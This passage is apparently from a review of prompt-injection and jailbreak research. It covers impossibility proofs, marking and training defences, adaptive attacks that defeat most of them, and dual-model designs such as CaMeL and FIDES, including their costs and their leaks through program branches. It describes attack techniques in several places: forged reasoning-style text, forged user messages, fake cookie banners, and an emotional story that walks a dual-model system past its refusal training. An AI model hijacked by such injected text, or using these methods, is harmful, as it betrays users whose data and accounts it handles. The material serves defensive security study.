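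A computer has checked the proof, but its scope is narrow. It guarantees failure only on a borderline prompt. To show that clearly dangerous prompts also get through, Bhatt and colleagues must assume that the danger rises steeply compared with how far the wrapper can reduce it. The proof also assumes a smooth path from safe prompts to unsafe ones, while real prompts consist of separate tokens. Most importantly, a filter that refuses prompts jumps suddenly from "unchanged" to "blocked", and Bhatt and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't cover such filters, safety training or changes to the model's architecture. In their second version, for finite sets of prompts, a complete defence must turn at least two different prompts into the same one, but this does little harm if the prompts were dangerous and both produce a refusal.

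Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, make an argument closer to David C's. They want a model's important decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool, to depend on what untrusted text means and not on how it is encoded. They argue that no model can guarantee this if it processes trusted and untrusted text together.

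Part of the proof asks how well anyone could tell the source of a piece of text from the model's internal representation of it. If the two sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½(1 − *TV*)

Here *TV*, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of representations, and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. At 0.98, the best possible guess about whether a text is trusted is wrong 1% of the time.

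Overlap is certain for single tokens, because a word like "the" starts with the same representation whoever wrote it. But the model then mixes information from the surrounding text, including role tags, into each token's representation. Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains after this mixing. The gardening experiment suggests that it probably does in current models, but the dispute is about how small training could make it.

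The proof also relies on a request having infinitely many possible encodings, so no finite amount of training can certify the model's behaviour on all of them. That rules out a guarantee but allows a very low failure rate. Pant and colleagues list designs that escape their theorem, including separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, strict limits on which tokens can influence which, and an external policy engine that authorises actions. CaMeL's interpreter is one such policy engine. Pant and colleagues compare the problem with buffer overflows, which took about three decades of layered defences to contain. Like David C, they recommend architectural defences.

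### What an attack costs

A proof that a successful attack exists doesn't show that anyone could find it in practice. Any password can be guessed, but a long random one is still secure because there are too many possibilities to try. Language models would be secure in the same way if the prompts that break them were rare enough and finding one didn't help attackers find others. Nobody has proved that this is the case, and attackers have often found that one successful prompt leads to others. Among these theorists, only Wolf and colleagues estimate how much effort an attack takes. Their estimate is low, though it depends on their two-source model.

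Companies that defend AI models have an advantage over employers that teach staff about phishing. OpenAI trained a language model to attack OpenAI's browser agent and gave it access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders don't get. The attacking model could test an attack in a simulator and revise it based on the agent's response before using it. When it found a new class of attack, OpenAI trained the agent to resist it and gave the new version to every Atlas user. An employer has to teach its staff one by one, as in the San Diego hospital trial.

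Attackers also benefit from copies of a model being identical, since a trick that works on one will probably work on the others until the developer fixes it. They can practise on their own account or on a model they have downloaded. A human target who gets suspicious may warn colleagues, whereas a model that resists an attack normally has no memory of it in the next conversation. Ye and colleagues cite research in which skilled human testers, adapting their attacks until one worked, broke leading models from late 2025 nearly every time, although the same models had near-perfect scores on fixed tests. Whether retraining can outpace such attackers is an empirical question.

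### Whose failure it is

When a reader of the 2024 essay objected that human assistants make mistakes too, Schneier replied that the kind of mistake matters as well as the number. People have thousands of years of experience with human assistants' mistakes, and workplaces have adapted to them. Controls designed for people may not suit an agent. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a conference talk by Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP. Fogel described attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker, because it already included everything the hijacked agent needed. In other cases, the agent's output changed the limits of the sandbox meant to contain it.

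Models don't necessarily make mistakes more often than people do. Schneier and Raghavan wrote that current models were "far more gullible than people", while OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human. In Anthropic's tests, single attacks on Claude Opus 5 almost always failed, while the email about vacation policy fooled nearly a third of the hospital staff who received it. The tests are too different to compare directly, but the claim that models are more gullible than people already looks doubtful for the best models.

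The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to phishing. It argues that phishing exploits human weaknesses such as inattention, and users can learn to do better, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that the company selling the product should fix. In its view, the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or at least implies that it's acceptable for agents to fall for scams.

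This argument has some merit. OpenAI's December post advised Atlas users to stay logged out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions, such as asking the agent to do whatever their emails require. Avoiding broad instructions gives up much of what makes an agent useful. But even if the flaw is technical and the vendor's responsibility, it may have no complete fix. The Decoder itself calls it "baked into the architecture".

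The Decoder also overestimates the value of training people, which did little in the hospital trial. Security keys, a technical measure that protects users who have already been fooled, worked much better. If the comparison with phishing is right, AI companies have more to do, because they can limit what a deceived agent is able to give away. OpenAI accepted this in March, when it recommended placing the same controls on an agent that a human worker would need in the same role.

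## Can a model be trained to tell instructions from data?

David C's argument that jailbreaks are a permanent risk depends on language models having no internal boundary between instructions and data. Several groups have tried to build one by marking the untrusted text, retraining the model or, in one case, changing the network itself.

A model can confuse instructions with data even when there is no attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) asked one of Microsoft's Phi-3 models to summarise a user's emails and told it never to act on requests inside them. In one email, one of the user's colleagues described a team-building event and asked for a quick reply to confirm receipt. The model sent the reply, although the request was meant for the user.

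### A question about crows

Zverev and colleagues built a test with 9,160 items to measure how often this happens. In one item, the model has to classify the sentiment of a passage about a disappointing product launch. The passage ends with an unrelated request to say what a group of crows is called. A model that treats the whole passage as data will answer "negative", while one that follows the request will also output "murder", a word that would hardly ever appear otherwise.

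The researchers run each item twice, with the crow question once among the instructions and once in the data. They then calculate a separation score:

separation = (items where the word appears only when the question is an instruction) ÷ (all items where the word appears when the question is an instruction)

A model that answers the question wherever it appears scores 0%, and one that answers it only as an instruction scores 100%.

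GPT-4 scored 20.8% and the older GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%. The larger or newer model in a family usually did worse, perhaps because it was better at doing two tasks at once. The test was harsh because it put the data in the user's message, and developers train models to do what users ask. With a prompt that specified which block of text to obey, GPT-4 scored 95.3%, although it had also helped to write the test.

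Fine-tuning raised the average score of seven smaller models from 37.5% to 95.5%. But when an extra request really was an instruction, the fine-tuned models carried it out only 50.0% of the time, down from 67.8%. They seem to have learned, in part, to ignore extra requests wherever they appear.

### Marking the untrusted text

The easiest approach is to change the model's input without retraining the model. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions developed at Microsoft. Delimiting puts symbols before and after the untrusted text and tells the model not to follow any instructions between them. Datamarking replaces every space with a mark, so "In this manner" becomes "In^this^manner". Encoding converts the whole text into a standard code such as base64, which capable models can read directly.

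Hines and colleagues tested these methods on 1,000 documents, each with a hidden instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, delimiters cut the attack's success rate by about half. Datamarking cut it from around 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. But encoding also made GPT-3.5 much worse at ordinary tasks, but not GPT-4. The researchers advised against relying on delimiters, because an attacker who learned which symbols a developer used could insert the same ones.

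*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a later paper from Google, found that inserting a marker every eight characters helped mainly by breaking the attack's words into unfamiliar tokens. If so, marking made the model less likely to recognise an order in the email, but didn't teach it that the email was untrusted. A later variant, which *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes, keeps changing the separators so that attackers can't predict them, but it still depends on the model treating the text they mark as untrusted.

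### Ranking the sources

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an "instruction hierarchy", the order of priority that role tags are meant to set. According to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), they fine-tuned models on artificial conflicts between higher- and lower-ranking instructions, and the models became better at resolving such conflicts. Researchers are still developing the method, and *IH-Challenge* (2026) provides a new training dataset for frontier models.

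*IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this goal from the separation that Zverev's group measured. A hierarchy determines which of two conflicting instructions prevails, while separation determines whether text should count as an instruction. A hierarchy therefore also applies to jailbreaks in which the user contradicts the system prompt.

Ranking sources only helps if the model can identify them. Ye and colleagues, whose gardening experiment suggested that models identify sources by style more than by tags, also tested this with attacks. They wrote text that imitated a model's private reasoning and put it where a user's message or a web page would go. These attacks succeeded about 60% of the time across six models on which standard jailbreaks almost never worked. Absurd justifications worked nearly as well as plausible ones. When the researchers kept the argument but stopped imitating the style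 of the model's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

The same weakness predicted whether ordinary injections would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the researchers' probe measured the least confusion about the text's source to 70% where it measured the most.

### Delimiters that an attacker can't type

*StruQ* (2024), short for "structured queries", follows the parameterised query more closely. Ordinary software puts the instruction and the data into separate fields, marks the fields with reserved tokens, and deletes any such tokens from the data so that an attacker can't forge the boundary. The researchers then fine-tuned models to follow only instructions in the instruction field. These models resisted a wide range of attacks written by people, but algorithms that optimised an attack token by token could still break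 them.

*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the reserved tokens but changes the training. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), SecAlign uses preference optimisation. Developers show the model two responses to the same input, a better one that follows the user and a worse one that follows the injected text, and train it to make the better one more likely. Optimised attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often as against StruQ. The SecAlign researchers took this as a hint that secure language models might be possible.

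Both methods originally seemed to make the models only slightly less useful. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) retested versions based on a small Llama model and found some loss of usefulness with each.

The first part of these defences works like a prepared statement, because the software deletes the reserved tokens from the data by a fixed rule, but the second part still depends on training.

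### Two vectors for one word

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "delete" normally gets the same embedding whether the user or a stranger wrote it, so the model has to infer who wrote it from the surrounding text. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes this step by rotating the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. Each pair of numbers (*a*, *b*) in the embedding becomes (−*b*, *a*). If the embedding of "delete" starts with 3 and 1 in an instruction, it starts with −1 and 3 in data.

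The software that assembles the input decides which tokens to rotate, so text in an email cannot change its own label. The researchers then fine-tuned the modified models on ordinary tasks, with no attacks in the training data. Across six models, separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than those of the same models using delimiters and a written warning. The average success rate of injections in text fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set, but only from 45% to 36% on a harder set.

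The rotation seems to cause the improvement. When the researchers gave injected text the unrotated embeddings of an instruction, a model followed that text almost twice as often.

In a version of Llama 3.1 8B with the rotation, a simple classifier could separate instructions from data perfectly from the first layer. But 47.3% of the harder attacks still succeeded against that model, only slightly fewer than the 50.5% without the rotation. The model often followed injected text even though it contained information about the text's source. The tests used only fixed attacks and single exchanges, so they don't show how well ASIDE would work against someone trying to defeat it.

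### What happened to twelve defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve other defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They objected that developers usually tested defences against old lists of attacks, or against general-purpose algorithms that ignored how the defence worked. They instead used adaptive attacks, which try an input, score the model's response, and use the score to improve the next attempt.

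The researchers generated attack attempts in four ways. One used calculations on the model's internal values, and another trained a second model by rewarding it for successful attacks. The third was an evolutionary search, in which a model produced variations on the best attempts so far. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 people.

Spotlighting had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark, but adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 95% of the time. For Meta SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, the figures were 2% and 96%. StruQ and Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed in every case tested. Three of the four filters tested let through over 90% of attacks, and the best, PIGuard, let through 71%. Two more defences relied on checks that the attacker supposedly didn't know about, and both failed. In a subset of scenarios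 used to compare attack methods, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

These rates don't measure how much effort an attack would take in practice. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and those attacking filters could see the filter's confidence score. The benchmarks also varied. Against StruQ, for example, an attacker only had to make the model output a chosen phrase. But these caveats don't easily explain the gap between 2% and 96% for the same defence. The low figure showed that Meta SecAlign could resist the attacks on the list, but it was very little guide to how the defence would handle other attacks.

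Nasr and colleagues pointed out that image-recognition models had gained real robustness when developers kept generating new attacks during training, instead of preparing a set in advance. Even then, the protection covered only the kinds of attack used in training.

### Training against an attacker that improves

OpenAI had already used this approach to protect its browser agent. The Hacker News (2026) describes GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI uses to find successful injections against its other models. OpenAI found that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The previous autumn, people had done better than automated attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Academic researchers are also turning to adversarial training, and *SecPO* (2026) applies it to models that receive untrusted text in a separate "input" role.

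OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query, which means the failure rate fell about 18-fold. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan.

The table gives some of the year's published rates. The coding figures come from Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised Anthropic's June system card. VentureBeat reported the figure for a graphical interface. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

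| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | Within 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 in each scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 in each scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by GPT-Red | Average per attack | About 0.05% |
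| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect attacks by GPT-Red | Average per query | 0.21% |

The companies used different attackers and counted attempts differently, so the rows aren't a ranking. OpenAI's figures are averages per query, and they would be higher if an attacker could keep trying. OpenAI also tested Astra with the family of attacker it had used in training, so a different attacker might do better. Even so, a single attack on a leading model now usually fails, which was far from true of the models Hines and colleagues tested.

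The improvement hasn't been steady. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on OpenAI's older test of known attacks, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on coding.

### Why training doesn't produce a parser

Those setbacks illustrate that a learned boundary is harder to preserve from one version to the next than a parser's. A new version of a database still treats a bound value as a value because engineers wrote that rule into the parser and can check that it is still there. Nobody can find the corresponding rule in a language model's weights, so developers can only test the model's behaviour on a sample of inputs. Retraining the model for another purpose may change that behaviour.

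More training could make failures extremely rare, which might be enough for many uses, but it's hard to see how training could guarantee that a model never fails. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly describes most current ways of separating instructions from data as best-effort heuristics that nobody can provably enforce.

A network with strict limits between tokens, which Pant and colleagues exempt from their proof, might do better. If it blocked every route from an email's tokens to the part that chooses tools, no wording in the email could affect that choice. This would be a real boundary inside the model, but the assistant then couldn't choose a tool based on anything an email said. CaMeL imposes much the same restriction from outside the model with its fixed plan. Even with the boundary inside the model, an email could supply a false value, such as an attacker's address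 in place of Bob's.

### Instructions the user wants followed

Models often should follow instructions in data, but all these methods assume they should ignore them. If the user had asked the assistant to deal with their email, confirming receipt to Daniel would have been right. A coding agent likewise needs to follow the setup instructions in a project's files. Harmless text can also distract a model. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) studies this effect with to-do notes and formatting hints, and reports that larger models are less robust to them.

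*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) centres its objection on text that can mislead an agent without giving it an instruction. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The agent needs to know whether the department head really did. Separating instructions from data won't help, because the claim of approval isn't an instruction. An agent that ignores all such claims will also ignore the true ones.

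Researchers tested how training a model to separate instructions from data affected an email assistant. A user asked the assistant only to summarise some emails, which invited it to send an acknowledgement. The original Llama 3.3 70B wrongly sent one in about half of cases, while SecAlign's version, trained to resist injection, did so in more than 85%. When asked to report suspicious content in a separate set of emails, SecAlign's version flagged 54.6% of the injections, compared with 89.8% for the original. These results come from one defence and one kind of assistant, but they suggest that training a model to ignore injected instructions can make it worse at judging what the user has authorised.

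Newer models also failed when the attacker could revise the email. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian let an attacking model revise the email up to 15 times in each of three runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 eventually sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised emails. Without further changes, the finished emails also worked 92.6% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 63.3% on GPT-5.4.

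Many of these attacks relied on a forged earlier message from the user. Better tracking of sources could stop that trick, because the mail system knows whether the user sent the message. It can't settle whether a stranger's claim is true, and here Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian offer a short proof. Imagine two situations that look identical to the agent after it has made every check available to it. In one the email is honest and the agent should act, and in the other it is an attack. The agent has the same information in both, so it acts with the same probability *p* in each. It falls for the attack with probability *p* and wrongly ignores the honest email with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates always add up to 1:

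*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

More training can change *p*, but it can't reduce the total. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof doesn't show how often such pairs occur, since that depends on what the agent can check. If an expenses system records approvals, the agent can use it to check the refund. A warning that an important client has been waiting since Monday is harder to check, and the agent may have to ask the user.

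## What dual-model and capability designs cost and leave open

Training can't guarantee that a model will ignore a hidden instruction, so designs like CaMeL and FIDES get their security guarantees from ordinary software around the model. These designs are useful only if the agent can still do its job, and researchers have mostly measured that on a single benchmark.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced 97 simulated tasks and 629 security tests for agents that use tools. Each agent works in an office suite, a bank, a travel-booking service or the messaging service Slack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations of task and attack in the benchmark. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarize unread emails and forward the summary to a team leader. An attacker might hide text in one of those emails that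 tells the agent to send the user's calendar to an outside server.

After each run, software checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's did. These checks can be wrong. Costa and colleagues reviewed the three attacks recorded as successful against FIDES with its policies switched on, and concluded that none had succeeded. In some of their tests, AgentDojo had counted an attack as successful even though a policy had blocked the tool call.

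AgentDojo's attacks are mostly fixed in advance, and results on fixed attacks very poorly predicted how trained defences would handle an attacker who adapts. This matters less for CaMeL and FIDES, because their security comes from rules that don't depend on an attack's wording. A successful attack on them suggests a bug or a gap in the rules. The share of ordinary tasks they complete is more informative than the attack results.

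### Tasks lost and tokens spent

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The second column shows how many tasks require steps that depend on what the agent reads.

| Setting | Steps depend on what the agent reads | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 5% | 75% | 37% | 59% |
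| Travel | 10% | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% |

The ordinary agent was compromised by 152 attacks. None succeeded against FIDES with its policies on, but 21 did with them off, because its planner could still open variables that held untrusted text. A stricter version that never opened them resisted every attack even without policies, but completed only 38% to 57% of tasks, depending on the setting. Adding policies to an ordinary agent stopped it from completing most of its banking and Slack tasks, because a single untrusted message made its whole conversation untrusted. FIDES hides such messages in variables, so it could complete more tasks under the same kind of policy.

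GPT-4o caused some of the remaining loss by confusing variable names and making unnecessary tool calls. With o1, a stronger model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. Today's models would probably do better. But a better planner can't complete a task that the policy forbids, and the policy forbade many of the failed banking tasks.

CaMeL's policies also reduce the number of tasks it completes. Garby and colleagues ran it three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Without policies, it completed 32 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 with MiMo-v2.5. With policies, it completed 18 with either model, and no attack succeeded in those completed runs. *AgentSys* (2026) likewise reports no successful attacks on CaMeL, which completed 30% of tasks in that test. Both groups were comparing CaMeL with their own system, so they had little reason to tune it well. But Garby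 and colleagues used a similar setup with and without policies, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the drop from about 70% to 37.5% in their test.

A few attacks do get through. *CapLite* (2026) counts 20 successes in 13,935 attempts against CaMeL with small models. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's original evaluation recorded two successes. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a document that the attacker controlled. In the other, the agent quoted some hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's software wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

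Estimates of CaMeL's overhead vary widely. *CapLite* measured 93,700 tokens per task for CaMeL and 28,000 for an undefended agent. In *AttriGuard* (2026), CaMeL's planner read about four times as many tokens as an undefended agent with one model and over ten times as many with another. CaMeL also raised the average task time from 14 seconds to 105 with the first model and from 11 to 165 with the second.

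Separation may not require this many tokens. *CapLite* also presents its own defence for small models. That defence stopped every attack and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL, using only 17,100 tokens. Recovering the lost tasks was harder. Three other defences had task completion rates 6 to 12 percentage points higher than that of *CapLite*'s defence, but they let through between 214 and 676 attacks.

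### When the instructions are in the file

In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent has to pay a bill by reading a file and following the instructions in it. FIDES treats the file as untrusted, so its policy blocks any transfer once the planner has read it. The policy is working as intended, but it prevents the agent from completing the task.

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori whose planner can make an exception by marking a piece of data as trusted. The planner must decide to do this, which is called endorsement, before reading the data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs. With another model, it completed 36 with endorsement and 30 without. Randori's advantage over CaMeL, which completed 18, isn't entirely due to endorsement, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies.

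Attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs against Randori. Both times, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Tracking the source of the data couldn't have distinguished the original instructions from the attacker's, because both came from the same file the user had told the agent to follow.

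An agent can sometimes check a value from an untrusted source against a trusted one. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and an agent that finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. Asking a second model whether the name is right would be risky, because an attacker could choose a name containing text meant to persuade that model. The system instead uses a trusted source to work out what to expect, without showing that source the name, and then compares the name with that expectation by a fixed rule. An attacker can make the comparison fail but can't get a name of their choice accepted. The check doesn't work when there is no trusted source for the value, such as when a user wants to buy a laptop with a certain feature and only the seller's description mentions it.

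These tasks may be more common in practice than in AgentDojo, where they make up about a fifth of tasks. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks in shopping, software development and daily life. Some include helpful instructions from third parties, which an agent can't simply ignore.

An attacker can also do harm without triggering any action. Suppose a traveller asks for the best-reviewed hotel in a city, and one hotel's owner has hidden an instruction in a review. The quarantined model recommends that hotel, and the controller displays the recommendation as planned. FIDES applies its policies to tool calls and lets the agent show untrusted text to the user. If the traveller books the hotel themselves, the policies on the agent's tools don't apply.

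### Labels, policies and tired users

Someone has to decide which data is trusted and what each tool may do with it. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company can't do this, because it has no list of the attacks it will face. Costa and colleagues also used an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although someone might have shared it more widely.

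Crude labels make agents fail some tasks. In one office task, the user asked for a password-reset link from their inbox. FIDES treated all email text as untrusted, so it couldn't tell a legitimate sender's link from a stranger's and failed to return the right one. A mail server can often authenticate the sender, but a developer would have to connect that information to the agent's labels and write a rule that uses it.

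One fallback is to ask the user. Seip and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests start approving them without reading. Even a careful user can grant too broad a permission. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives an example in which Alice reads her agent's proposed reply and approves it. The system records this as permission to send one message. A hidden instruction makes the agent send her private data first. This uses up the permission, so the system blocks the reply she approved.

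The system should instead approve the exact message. An attacker who could time the agent's steps might still learn whether the private data matched the approved reply, because a matching message would go out slightly early, but this would reveal far less than leaking the data itself.

### Leaks through a branch

A program can also reveal a secret without sending it. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's labels miss a trick known since the 1970s. Suppose an outsider shouldn't learn whether a customer's bank balance is above some threshold:

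```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("outsider@example.com", "rich!")
```

If the balance is high, the program sets `tmp` to false, and CaMeL labels `tmp` as secret because its value depended on the balance. The program then skips the line that changes `rich`, so `rich` stays true and keeps its public label, and CaMeL allows the email. If the balance is low, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. The outsider learns whether the balance is high from whether the email arrives.

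CaMeL relabels variables only in the branch the program takes, so it misses a leak that depends on the branch the program skips. An attacker can't write such a program, because the planner writes the code before reading untrusted text, and a non-malicious planner would be unlikely to write one. The flaw matters mainly because it shows that a tracking system can look correct and still miss leaks.

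Garby and colleagues found another flaw in the way CaMeL retries a program after an error. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt can depend on a secret, and CaMeL doesn't track that dependence from one attempt to the next. Each attempt could reveal one bit, so 32 attempts could reveal a 32-bit number. Randori avoids this by testing and repairing its program on invented data before running it on the real account.

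Their programming language, the LLMbda calculus, rules out such holes by labelling every value and the conversation with the model. Anything a program does inside a branch that depends on a secret also counts as secret, so the program can't add a message to a public conversation there. Relabelling the conversation as secret inside the branch would still leak information, because the conversation would be secret in one run and public in the other, revealing which branch the program took.

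Because the calculus has noninterference, changing a secret makes no difference to what an outsider can see, except that it may affect whether the program finishes. Garby and colleagues put a limit on this leak. If the program fails to finish with probability *d*₁ for one secret and *d*₂ for another, the total variation distance between the two distributions of public results is at most

(*d*₁ + *d*₂)/2

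If the failure rates are 2% and 4%, the distance is at most 0.03, and if the program always finishes, it is zero.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Noninterference is too strict for many useful agents. Suppose Alice wants an assistant to send her availability to anyone who asks for a meeting. The reply depends on her private calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference even when nobody attacks it.

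Dongol proposes comparing the assistant with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and the same software checking its tool calls, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The assistant has relative security if an attacker can't use it to learn more about any secret than they could learn from the reference. An injection that makes the assistant send Alice's calendar doesn't violate relative security, because the attacker could have got the calendar from the reference by asking for a meeting. But an injection that makes it send her password-reset code does, because the reference never sends the code to anyone.

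Dongol proved results for 25 small example agents, and a computer checked the proofs. A more general theorem covers any plan fixed in advance. If the system permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the agent is relatively secure. This assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the model doesn't use secrets to decide when to obey. But an assistant that loses its email tool after reading a message can't reply to it.

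One of the 25 agents uses two models and CaMeL-style tags. If the quarantined model puts private notes into an answer, the answer gets a private tag and the system refuses to send it. This is secure whatever the quarantined model does, but it also blocks legitimate replies that use the notes. In a variant, the plan queries the quarantined model and sends the outsider a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are constants in the plan, so neither has a private tag. But an injection can make the answer depend on the notes, and the number then reveals one bit about them.

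This variant represents CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL also has a strict mode, which tags values with the conditions that led to them and should close this channel, but Dongol leaves that mode to future work.

Relative security can also be too lenient. A system that refuses every call passes, because the reference can't do anything either. An agent whose job includes telling a stranger whether a guess at a PIN is right also passes, even if an injection makes it send the whole PIN, because for any two PINs there is a guess that would distinguish them. The PIN agent fails Dongol's stricter version of the test, which fixes the reference's inputs without knowledge of the secret.

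### Planning before seeing the screen

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and then clicking or typing. They did this even though such agents seem incompatible with a plan fixed in advance, because the plan is made before the screen's contents are known.

Their planner writes a program that covers the situations it expects. In a typical step, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, and another quarantined model then determines whether, say, a cookie banner is visible. If it is, the program gets the button's position and clicks there. Otherwise it moves on. The programs average 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for CaMeL's programs in AgentDojo.

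The researchers tested this on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed when it could watch the screen normally. The protected version completed 28% on its first attempt and 57% within five. The 57% figure applies in practice only if something can recognise which attempt worked and failed attempts do no harm. The second condition is reasonable to assume in a simulator, but less so when the agent is sending email.

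Hidden text can't add a step to the plan, but what appears on the screen can still make the agent take the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues made an advertisement that looked like a cookie banner. When the program queried the vision model for the position of the cookie button, the model returned the position of the advertisement, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. CaMeL's policies are little help against this because, although a policy can check an action like "send this file to this address", a click at a certain position could do almost anything.

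The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, but an attacker could make an advertisement's code, as well as its appearance, resemble a cookie banner's. They also had a second model check the first one's answer, but small changes to the advertisement's pixels defeated that check. Attacks that need several coordinated deceptions, such as redirecting a bank transfer, should be much harder.

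Seip and colleagues tested this version of CaMeL on 36 computer tasks. It completed 8.3% of them, compared with 58.3% for an unprotected agent. Their alternative shows the planner the parts of the screen that the site's operator controls, such as menus and buttons, and masks anything a stranger could have written. It completed 31% of the tasks with one planner and 39% with another. None of the injection attacks they tried on either protected system succeeded. Their system used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times with caching. It also doesn't protect secrets, so the agent might still post private information in public.

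### Why adoption may be slow

Seip and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the safety of AI agents rested on training and safety classifiers. Some products do have narrower rules outside the model, such as Microsoft's block on images that leak data and OpenAI's check on web addresses. The code for CaMeL and FIDES is public, so lack of access isn't what limits adoption of the full designs.

Web developers were slow to adopt prepared statements even though switching took very little effort. A prepared statement runs the same query and returns the same rows, so customers don't notice the change. A protected agent would be noticeably slower and refuse some of its users' requests, and its developers would have to label their data and write a policy for each tool.

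Buyers would be comparing these designs with models that already resist most attacks. Seip and colleagues ran ten of their hardest injection tasks on Claude Opus 5 with its standard safeguards. It completed all ten and resisted every attack. Two attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, both using emails from an address resembling a colleague's. Ten tests are too few to show that Opus 5 is safe, since a model with a 25% chance of failing each test would still pass all ten about 6% of the time. But buyers may well prefer a model that completes every task to a protected agent that completes half.

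The trade-off is better for office work, where a planner can set the steps in advance for 95% of AgentDojo's tasks. Email and file-sharing services already record who sent a message and who may open a document, so their vendors could supply the labels and basic policies, much as web frameworks supply parameterised queries by default.

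## Can any structural measure stop a user who is the attacker?

CaMeL and FIDES restrict what third-party text can make an assistant do, but both trust the user's request, so neither stops a jailbreak written by the user.

### A jailbreak in a dual-LLM system

Suppose the user of a dual-LLM assistant asks how to make napalm and wraps the question in a sentimental story.

1. The controller passes the whole message to the privileged model, because it comes from the user.
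2. The privileged model needs no email or web page to write a story, so it doesn't call the quarantined model or any tool.
3. The story gets past the model's refusal training, and the model writes out the instructions.
4. The controller shows the answer to the user.

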